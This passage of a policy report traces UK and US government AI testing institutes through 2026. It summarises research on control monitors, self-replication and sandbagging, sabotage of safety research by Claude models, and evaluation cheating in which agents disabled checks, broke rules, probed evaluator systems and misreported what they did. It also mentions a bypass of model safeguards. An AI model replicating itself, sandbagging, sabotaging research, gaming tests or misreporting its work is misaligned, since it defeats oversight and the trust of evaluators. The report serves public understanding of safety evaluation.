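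The control team studies protections such as having a second AI monitor the model, restricting what the model can access, and having people review suspicious actions. A red team tests these protections by using a stand-in for a misaligned model to try to defeat them in a realistic copy of an AI company's software environment. The team focuses on AI companies because a model with access to their code and infrastructure would have unusual opportunities to steal weights or sabotage safety research. By July 2026, the institute was also testing the monitors that frontier companies use internally.

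This work fits easily into a security institute, and the agenda includes finding out which defences against human intruders also work against AI agents. The alignment team's work is further from ordinary security. The institute funds it because control depends partly on people checking what AI systems do, and it expects that human checkers will eventually be unable to keep up.

The alignment team chose honesty as its first aim. AISI explains that a deceptive system can hide the information people need to judge it, whereas people could ask an honest one whether a plan would cause harm. The team hopes to prove that certain kinds of training, such as Geoffrey Irving's "debate", would produce an honest system given enough data, time and computing power. It would then need separate evidence that real training comes close enough to those conditions.

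Two problems show how far off this is. First, in some forms of debate, a dishonest AI can quickly produce an argument that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute. Second, even if researchers prove that a system answers correctly with probability 1 − ε, where ε is very small, a capable misaligned system might choose when to make the remaining errors. Learning theory normally treats those errors as random. Security engineering likewise differs from safety engineering in guarding against an adversary rather than chance, but here the adversary is the system itself.

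### The Alignment Project

The alignment team planned to split such problems into smaller ones and pay specialists in other fields to solve them. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a grant fund of just over £15 million. Irving, by then the institute's chief scientist, said progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development", according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The UK government offered researchers up to £1 million each, and Amazon's cloud business contributed up to £5 million in computing credits.

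By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. In AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and chose 60, which works out at about £450,000 each on average. The topics range across mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Three of the projects give an idea of the variety:

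- LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in language that people can read.
- Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules, incentives and control over what an AI system remembers could shape its behaviour.
- Physicists at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

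The £27 million comes from other funders as well as the British government, so it doesn't measure how much the government spends on alignment. The other funders listed in AISI's *The Alignment Project* include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, several philanthropic and venture funds, and Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies' contributions create another overlap of interests, because AISI tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models while it distributes their money.

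The fund's future is also uncertain. In February the institute said that applications for the next round would open in the summer. By August it had written on its website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants.

### The *Frontier AI Trends Report*

On 18 December 2025 AISI published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends in two years of testing. The report covers more than 30 models and draws on question sets, simulated environments for agents and experiments with human users, among other tests. Researchers usually ran each task ten times per model. A full section deals with loss of control, which the institute calls a possibility that many experts take seriously.

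That section concentrates on two abilities that a model would need to evade human control. One is self-replication, or making working copies of itself elsewhere. The institute had built a benchmark, RepliBench, that divides this into obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model and keeping the copy running. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves and maintain access. The tasks were simplified, and in a real attempt a model would have to complete all the stages in sequence without being detected.

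The other ability is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, hiding what it can do. Models could do this when researchers told them to. To see whether they also did it unprompted, the institute used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests. It found no case of a model reasoning openly about underperforming, though in a few cases a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently.

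The institute acknowledges that the search could only find sandbagging that left signs in the transcripts. Its researchers had also tried "deception probes", which look for signs of sandbagging in a model's internal activity. These worked well on small models, but their accuracy fell when a larger model performed a more complex task with external tools.

These results cover models released by October 2025, and the institute found no evidence that any had spontaneously tried to replicate themselves or sandbag. Within a year, it disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

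### Would a model sabotage safety research?

AI companies increasingly use their models to help with safety research. A misaligned model in that role could make its successors less safe without anyone noticing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI began testing for this by placing models in simulated jobs as research assistants at a frontier lab. In November 2025 AISI reported finding no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused certain safety research tasks.

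AISI then expanded the tests in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026). It worked with Anthropic to test Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 before their release, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The researchers wrote 297 scenarios that varied the purpose and method of the research and whether it threatened the tested model's continued operation. The model had to carry out each task alone. Other language models graded the transcripts, and people reviewed them.

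None of the four models sabotaged the research unprompted, and the two newest hardly ever refused to help. In the second experiment, the researchers used a separate model to write the beginning of a sabotage attempt, including its reasoning, and presented it to the tested model as that model's own earlier work. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued after a history that included explicit reasoning about sabotage, its reasoning did not match its presentation of the work in 65% of cases. For Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 5% to 8%.

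The continuation test is artificial, but something like it could happen at a company where one model takes over a task from another. The result of the unprompted test is less reassuring because all four models, when asked, could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from real use. They may have behaved well because they recognised a test, but the experiment doesn't show whether they did.

The institute has also criticised other people's research on misalignment. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes the institute's critique of experiments on "scheming", in which a model tries to get round human oversight, and quotes researchers who defend their methods. One of them, Lynch, who had worked on a study in which models resorted to blackmail, said that the models could always have accepted being replaced. The institute would have had little reason to start this argument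 if it used loss of control only to justify its budget.

### Two studies of cheating

Both governments' testers have published studies of AI agents that cheat in evaluations. The US centre published first, in December 2025. Its researchers, Hamin and Edelman, used an AI tool to search records of old tests, and people checked every successful case they reported. Some models had looked up the answers online. Others had switched off the checks meant to show whether their code worked, or had crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

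NIST reports that cheating led to a successful result in 0.1% to 0.3% of records on most measures, and in 4.8% on an internal cyber benchmark. These are minimum figures because the tool may have missed cases. The researchers recommend reviewing transcripts, closing loopholes and giving models clear rules.

The UK's AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* in July 2026. Models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, within rules that limited what they could attack. All five models broke those rules at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1%. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more, which suggested to the institute that training, including alignment training, strongly affects the behaviour.

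In one test, a mistake in the setup made the task impossible. The model tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems by running code on an outside internet service, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but the institute said that the same attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

When the researchers asked the models what they had done, the models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

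| | US centre, December 2025 | UK institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of cheating | Exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it works in practice | Taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules |
| What the researchers counted | Successful cheating | Attempts, whether or not they succeeded |
| Main concern | Whether test scores are valid | Whether people can trust a model to do what they intended, as well as valid scores |
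| Questions about the model's conduct | Left for separate study | Whether it admitted cheating, and what it wrote while deciding |

The two studies describe similar behaviour, but only the British one treats it as an alignment question. The US researchers did not try to judge what a model had understood about the rules, and NIST calls a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions a "separate" issue. That limit is sensible for a study of measurement, but the US centre has not published a companion study on the separate issue.

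NIST currently lists six tasks for the centre, and none of them mentions misalignment. The centre's other published work on how models behave has mostly concerned outside attackers. For example, the centre, then called CAISI, wrote about competitions in which people look for new ways to attack AI models.

### Loss of control as a threat to the state

British security officials were also starting to talk about loss of control. In July 2025 the research organisation RAND Europe published a government-commissioned report on how to prepare for loss-of-control incidents. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, the report's main recommendations were that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on how to detect it, and that developers prepare ways to contain an incident quickly. It also recommended that governments consider compulsory reporting and protect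 whistleblowers at AI companies.

In his annual speech on threats to Britain on 16 October, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, spoke of "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems" that might evade human control. He thought it would be "reckless" to ignore the possibility that AI could cause harm, though he said it might never "mean" any and that he was not predicting "Hollywood movie scenarios". He expected MI5, GCHQ and the UK institute to be thinking about these risks already.

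MI5 normally deals with spies and terrorists, so its willingness to treat a danger with no hostile person behind it as a security matter affects what "security" means. McCallum's words also gave politicians a respectable source to quote. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, quoted them in his question for a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, which asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. The Library's briefing for the debate presents the institute's control and alignment teams as a large part of the answer.

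The briefing also shows that the teams had little legal backing. Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but had not published a bill. In December 2025 Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said she was considering action in specific areas rather than "a big all-encompassing bill". The institute could therefore study loss of control but could not require a company to act on its findings. In October 2026 *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

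### Money and staff

In October 2025 DSIT gave AISI £66 million for the 2025–26 financial year and planned to give it £60 million a year after that until 2029–30, "to maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). Inflation would have slightly reduced what the flat budget could buy each year, while the department's total research budget was to grow in real terms. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models.

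The government changed its funding plans after the AI incidents of summer 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the October budget package included an extra £120 million for the institute, equal to two years of its planned funding. Ministers said the package was needed to withstand "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises to keep the country "safe from threats". Loss of control could easily count as an emerging threat, but so could many other things, and the institute's cyber and biology teams also have a strong claim to the money.

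The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has also lost staff. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director, and the centre had stopped publishing its research.

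### Was there a "verification retreat"?

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that governments and companies have moved away from the checks that new AI laws need. Laws such as those in California and the EU increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape control. But evaluations mostly observe what a model does, and a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it. Testers therefore also need to examine a model's internal workings.

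Seth and Sankarapu describe two retreats from this goal. Some leading companies, Google DeepMind in particular, have scaled back their most ambitious attempts to work out how models function internally. For the institutional retreat, they cite the renaming of the UK institute, the replacement of the US one, and the change in the global summits' themes from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". They accept that each change had its own cause and that behavioural testing has expanded at the UK institute and elsewhere.

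"Retreat" is the wrong word for the UK institute's research. Its deception probes are an attempt to look inside models, and in July 2025 it published an introduction to its "white box" control research, which has the same aim. The paper's institutional evidence about Britain is mainly a new name and a narrower remit, which dropped bias but kept loss of control. The paper has a better case in the United States, where Lutnick's task list omitted Biden's instruction to test for autonomy, though tests for catastrophic misuse continued.

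The technical argument is much stronger, and the UK institute's results support it. Its researchers couldn't rule out that models behaved well because they recognised a test. In the cheating study, they didn't have full access even to the written reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, let alone a right to examine the models' internal workings. But Seth and Sankarapu's remedy may not be ready. They cite an experiment in which probes detected 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate, whereas the UK institute's probes became less accurate on a larger model doing more realistic work.

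### Did the security label protect alignment research?

Defenders of the British change can cite ministers' descriptions of the Alignment Project. In Government Transformation's *UK leads global push on safe AI with £15m Alignment Project*, Peter Kyle said alignment had been "at the heart" of the institute's work since its first day, and described that work as "safeguarding our national security". The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists the project alongside cooperation with the National Cyber Security Centre. Officials evidently found it easy to present alignment as security, and MI5's speech made it easier.

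This shows that the institute could do alignment research under the security label, but not that the research needed the label's protection. The institute had recruited Irving a year before the name change, and in August 2024 it was already planning safety cases about loss of control. Canada and Australia have kept "safety" in their institutes' names, and both help to pay for the Alignment Project. No British minister is known to have threatened the alignment team's budget, so there is no clear case of the new name protecting it.

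The security label may have helped more with funding for the institute as a whole. A Treasury looking for savings will find it harder to cut a body that MI5 mentions alongside GCHQ. The £120 million increase is consistent with this, but it followed a summer of alarming incidents that would also have strengthened the case for an AI Safety Institute.

### Why the two countries differ

The UK institute, which put "security" in its name, does far more research on misalignment than the US centre, whose name has never included the word. The opposite would be expected if adopting the word had led institutes to drop such research.

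The difference is partly due to funding, and the funding gap predates both name changes. The US centre's budget would have been too small for a grant programme like the Alignment Project even if the centre had kept its original name.

But studying misalignment need not be expensive. Hamin and Edelman worked from records the centre already had, and could have asked some of the questions about the models' conduct that the British researchers later asked. The wording of the mandate probably mattered, because the US centre's instructions favour demonstrable risks and foreign competition. Kyle's public support in Munich for research on loss of control gave the UK institute's staff political cover to continue.

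Politics also made it easier for the British researchers to plan ahead. Conservative ministers founded the institute, Labour ministers kept it, and it has since survived another change of prime minister and a move to a different department with its research on loss of control intact. In Washington, "AI safety" had become associated with one party by 2025, and the centre then went through several leaders in little more than a year. ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. More money would let it hire people who study misalignment, but misalignment would still not be on its task list.

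## 2024 to 2026: what happened to scientific cooperation between governments

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, Britain and the United States, which had recently founded their institutes, joined eight other countries and the European Union in promising to cooperate on the science of AI safety. According to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they might share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor incidents and write tests together. They wanted "openness, transparency, and reciprocity", but they also promised "appropriate research security practices". Governments were already trying to balance openness with security before either institute changed its name.

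### The network's first meeting

The United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the US centre as chair. China was not a member, though the programme included scientists from governments outside the network. The members hoped to start "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety", according to their mission statement in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

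NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* lists the network's first results. Governments and foundations committed more than $11 million to research on the risks of AI-generated content, such as fraud and sexual images made without consent. The members agreed on six qualities of a good risk assessment, including transparency and reproducibility. The US centre announced its national security taskforce, TRAINS, at the same time, so American officials evidently saw no conflict between open science with allies and closed testing with their own security agencies.

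### Three joint tests

The network's members have run three numbered joint testing exercises, mainly to learn how institutes in different countries can get comparable results.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore and United Kingdom |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Unnamed models working as agents |
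| Subjects | Academic knowledge, false statements, languages | Safeguards in ten languages | Fraud, data leaks, cybersecurity |
| United States named as a participant | Yes | No | No |

In the first exercise, the testers found that small differences in method could change a model's score. For the second, they translated more than 6,000 prompts to see whether safeguards worked as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, even in widely used languages such as Japanese and Mandarin. The safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In Cantonese, Malay, Kiswahili and some other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then provided part of the harmful instructions anyway, which testing only in English would have missed.

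The third exercise tested agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 156 tasks in each language. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller one. These low rates overstate the danger, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't complete one. Canada's team noticed the opposite problem in Farsi, where agents often left harmful tasks half finished because they couldn't use the translated tools. The team expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

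The UK institute led the cybersecurity tests. The researchers found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Publishing only the scores might have made the models look less capable than they were.

It is unclear why the United States isn't named in the second and third exercises. NIST had described the first as a pilot for a broader test before the Paris summit. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) dates the second to 10 February 2025, three weeks after President Trump took office, so the American absence came before the US centre received its new tasks in June. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* mentions ten countries, but that may be the size of the network.

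The United States stayed in the network. Its representatives attended the July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, according to the Australian government. Some members also test models together outside the network's numbered exercises. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes how South Korea and Singapore checked whether agents leaked data while doing ordinary office tasks. The UK institute and the US centre assessed Kimi K3 together.

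### A name without "safety" or "security"

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes announced its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the missing word. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. Britain became the network's coordinator, and the United States remained a member.

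The members chose terms closer to NIST's traditional work on measurement instead of putting "security" in the name, as Britain had done. These terms also suited a group whose members had begun giving their own institutes different names. No published document shows that Washington asked for the change.

The network's work has become more technical too. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what members agreed on in San Diego, such as setting clear objectives, reporting uncertainty and letting others repeat a test. Participants had not agreed whether a test should start from a "risk model", a theory of how what it measures could lead to real harm. Members had made risk assessment one of their three main topics in 2024.

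They met again in Seoul in July 2026, when they completed their first guidance document. It advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, getting the best performance out of a model and keeping proper records. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says it builds on a NIST publication and names agents as the next priority. The network is still active, and American methods influence its work, but it has published much more about how to test a model than about which results should worry a government.

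### The American instruction to oppose foreign regulation

The US centre is tasked with opposing foreign regulation and securing American dominance of standards, and NIST still lists this task on the centre's web page. This puts the centre's staff in an awkward position in the network, because one of their partners, the European Commission's AI Office, enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office was also one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in the third exercise, according to the Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

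If the members agreed on a test for dangerous cyber skills and on the score at which a model needs stronger safeguards, European officials could cite that agreement when enforcing their rules against an American company. The centre's staff therefore have a reason to support common methods but resist common thresholds. The network's published work fits this pattern, but that could also be because thresholds are hard to set and most of the institutes are not regulators.

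The instruction also gives the Americans a reason to stay, because they can't dominate standards that others write without them. Even the Biden administration had hoped that the network would help "avoid a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". The greater harm may be to trust, because when an American scientist objects to a proposed test, colleagues from other countries now have to consider whether the objection is scientific or commercial.

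### The International AI Safety Report and the India summit

The International AI Safety Report involves a wider group than the network, and 30 countries backed its 2025 edition. It summarises research rather than setting policy, but governments had promised at Seoul to use it to guide their policies "where appropriate".

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in February 2026, shortly before the next AI summit. Britain, China and the EU supported it, but the United States did not, as Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, confirmed at the time. Researchers at American universities and companies still contributed, but the country with the leading AI developers no longer endorsed the main shared account of the risks.

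Later that month, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which focused on access to AI and its use in development. The United States and China both endorsed the closing declaration, which was voluntary and very general. The American endorsement was a modest diplomatic improvement, since the United States had refused to sign the Paris statement, but in New Delhi American officials also rejected global governance of AI. The summit did not revive the negotiations on frontier risks that had begun at Bletchley Park.

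### How a security framing can hinder science

Classification is the most direct obstacle. The network's members want other researchers to be able to repeat their tests, but the United States has used a classified benchmark since June 2026, and people without clearance cannot repeat tests that rely on it. Some secrecy is necessary. Canada's institute recommends being as open as possible about a test's purpose and methods while withholding dangerous details about weapons, cyberattacks and jailbreaks. Publishing test questions can also spoil them, because developers may include them in training data. But security agencies have much stronger reasons to keep a borderline result secret than to publish it.

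A government may also share its results only with allies, as Kyle promised to do with the UK institute's tests of foreign models. If British testers found a dangerous flaw in a Chinese model and told only their allies, the developer couldn't fix it, and people in allied countries who used the model would still be exposed to it.

Export controls can also hinder cooperation, because under American law showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export even if both people are in the same laboratory. Published research is generally exempt, so the rules mostly affect unpublished work, which includes much of what companies know about the weaknesses of their own safeguards. Suspicion can discourage cooperation even where the law allows it. Hendrycks and colleagues expected strict security to drive Chinese researchers out of American labs, and some of those researchers work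 on safety.

### How it can help

Security agencies already have ways to exchange secrets with allies, and a scientist at a civilian institute may learn more through these channels than from a public report. The agencies also have experience of limited cooperation with rivals, which Chinese specialists have advocated for AI. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University warns that one government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation, and that small groups could use AI to cause biological harm. Rival governments can discuss both dangers without first trusting each other.

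A Tsinghua scholar, quoted in the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, called a "sweeping cooperation framework" between the United States and China "unrealistic". She preferred narrow projects, such as technical exchanges on testing, exercises based on imagined accidents, and ways to communicate about incidents.

In a 2025 paper, Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues studied which projects geopolitical rivals could safely cooperate on. They considered whether a project might advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. They concluded that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, for example that a data centre is not training a forbidden model. Both sides have to trust the method, so each benefits if the other understands it.

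Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to share. A rival could learn from a detailed biological test which steps in making a weapon experts consider difficult, and an attacker could use a list of successful jailbreaks. Two governments could still compare how they calculate uncertainty or detect cheating, which is close to what the network does now.

The first Singapore Consensus, from 2025, makes a similar argument. Researchers from 11 countries, including the United States and China, drew up common priorities for assessing AI systems, building trustworthy ones and controlling them after release. They noted that competing aircraft manufacturers share safety information because an accident hurts the whole industry, and thought that AI developers and governments could do the same with some risk assessments and standards. The analogy is weaker for governments because, unlike aircraft manufacturers,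 they may want to exploit faults in each other's systems during a war.

### American and Chinese talks in 2026

The United States and China held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes an American team led by the White House National Security Council and the State Department, which treated the talks mainly as a way to manage risk. China was more interested in stabilising the wider relationship. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

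The Geneva channel ended with the change of American president. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed. But the network of institutes survived, which suggests that technical bodies can keep some contacts going when political contacts lapse.

In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to try again to hold talks on AI, after a gap of more than two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls that gap remarkable. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and thought meetings could begin within four to eight weeks. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that the governments had not set a date or an agenda, and that China wanted technical rather than political talks. In September, officials discussed AI during trade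 consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

At the Washington summit later that month, the US and Chinese governments agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They published separate texts with nearly identical wording. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026", while Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) has "in November 2026".

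Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026).

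| Meeting | What governments put in writing | What leaders and officials said |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue | Bessent wanted to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors |
| Washington, September | Both governments listed the dialogue and the incident channel | Xi said AI must develop under human control |
| Shenzhen, November | China's account said AI should stay "always under human control" | Trump spoke of "joint guardrails"; Bessent spoke of human involvement in military decisions |

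If Bessent was right, the Shenzhen agreement goes well beyond the 2024 one, which covered only nuclear weapons. But an agreement that exists only in one official's account is easy to deny or reinterpret. China put its phrase in writing, but in its own account and without explaining what "human control" would require. The phrase could refer to weapons, misaligned systems that resist correction, or both. Xi had used similar language in September, when, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

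The talks give some support to the idea that security concerns can bring rivals together. Bessent's stated aim was to prevent misuse, and the clearest result was the kind of channel the Tsinghua scholar had recommended. The two armed forces also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

There has been much less progress on scientific cooperation. The September texts don't mention joint tests, shared data or alignment research, although China had sought technical discussions. China is still outside the network, and the US centre has orders to look for vulnerabilities in "adversaries'" systems. Security arguments have so far helped the US and China plan to warn each other about accidents, but haven't helped them study those accidents together.

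Even giving the warnings may be difficult, because neither government defined an AI incident in the September texts. If an AI agent in one country broke into a company in the other, officials would have to decide whether to report a malfunction, deny an attack or say nothing until they knew which it was.

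## 2026: classified cyber tests and the second renaming of the US centre

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find serious flaws in software and exploit them without human help. The company did not release it to the public. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, only a limited group of companies and organisations received access, to look for security vulnerabilities.

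The most dangerous flaws are "zero-days", which the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Banks and hospitals can patch many of these holes if they get a model that finds them a month before criminals do, but attackers may be quicker if everyone gets it on the same day. American officials had previously let companies decide who got a new model first, but after Mythos they wanted a say in that decision.

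### From Mythos to an executive order

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the US centre test their models before release. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this "a sharp change" for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Axios used the word "safety" in its headline, but the department said the tests would "advance the state of AI security".

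Trump abandoned a first draft of an executive order that month. Tom's Hardware reported that the draft would have given the government 90 days to examine a model, while the order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30. The order names no model and refers only to "new national security considerations". But *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, says that Mythos triggered the order, and the order's narrow focus on hacking supports that claim.

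### The text of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to build a "classified benchmarking process" that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They must also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

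That phrase could mean that the director decides only where the threshold lies, or also which models cross it. Commentators have generally assumed that the director decides both. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), objected that although a company can decline to hand over its model, it can't refuse the label, which rests on a benchmark "you can't see or contest". He is right about the label, though the order attaches no duties to it.

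The same section asks for a voluntary framework under which developers could:

- ask the government whether a model they are building counts as covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would use the model to protect critical infrastructure

In the text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a review before public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that offered two days would still be taking part.

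The last clause of section 3 rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck argues that the White House had little choice, calling a voluntary scheme "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress".

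The order differs from the one Trump revoked in 2025 in almost every important respect:

| | Biden's Order 14110, October 2023 | Trump's Order 14409, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How a model qualifies | A published amount of computing power | A classified measure of cyber capability |
| Dangers that count | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evading human control | Cyberattacks |
| Developers' obligations | Report on training, protection of weights and test results | None |
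| NIST's role | Writes the testing guidelines | Consulted by the lead agencies |

The new order would not cover a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. It also leaves out loss of control. Another section directs prosecutors to pursue "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers, which assumes a human offender. That section does not obviously apply to a model that breaks in without instructions, as OpenAI's models did to the company Hugging Face in July.

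The Congressional Research Service said the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer refused to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. It also warned that federal systems holding companies' model details could attract attackers.

### The memorandum of 5 June

Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which mainly aims to get frontier models to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. It requires the systems that national security agencies adopt to be "steerable, and controllable". It also directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help companies protect data centres and advanced AI technology, including through joint testing and research.

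The order covers the damage a model could do in the wrong hands, while the memorandum's requirement is about whether a model does what it is told. A test of whether a model follows instructions could help an agency, but the classified benchmark doesn't provide one.

It is also unclear who should control AI systems. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Officials who asked for "controllable" systems in June may have been thinking of suppliers that restrict how their models are used, as well as models that don't follow instructions.

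### Why Anthropic switched off two models

The government took action affecting two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but did not order the company to switch them off for everyone. In its July briefing, the Congressional Research Service described the action in passing as requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model.

Fable 5 had the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5 but more safeguards, and Anthropic had released it to the public only days earlier. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way round the safeguards. The bypass reportedly gave access to the model's full hacking capabilities, including finding zero-days and writing code to exploit them.

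On 12 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models worldwide. It called the order a "misunderstanding" and said that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to LBC (2026).

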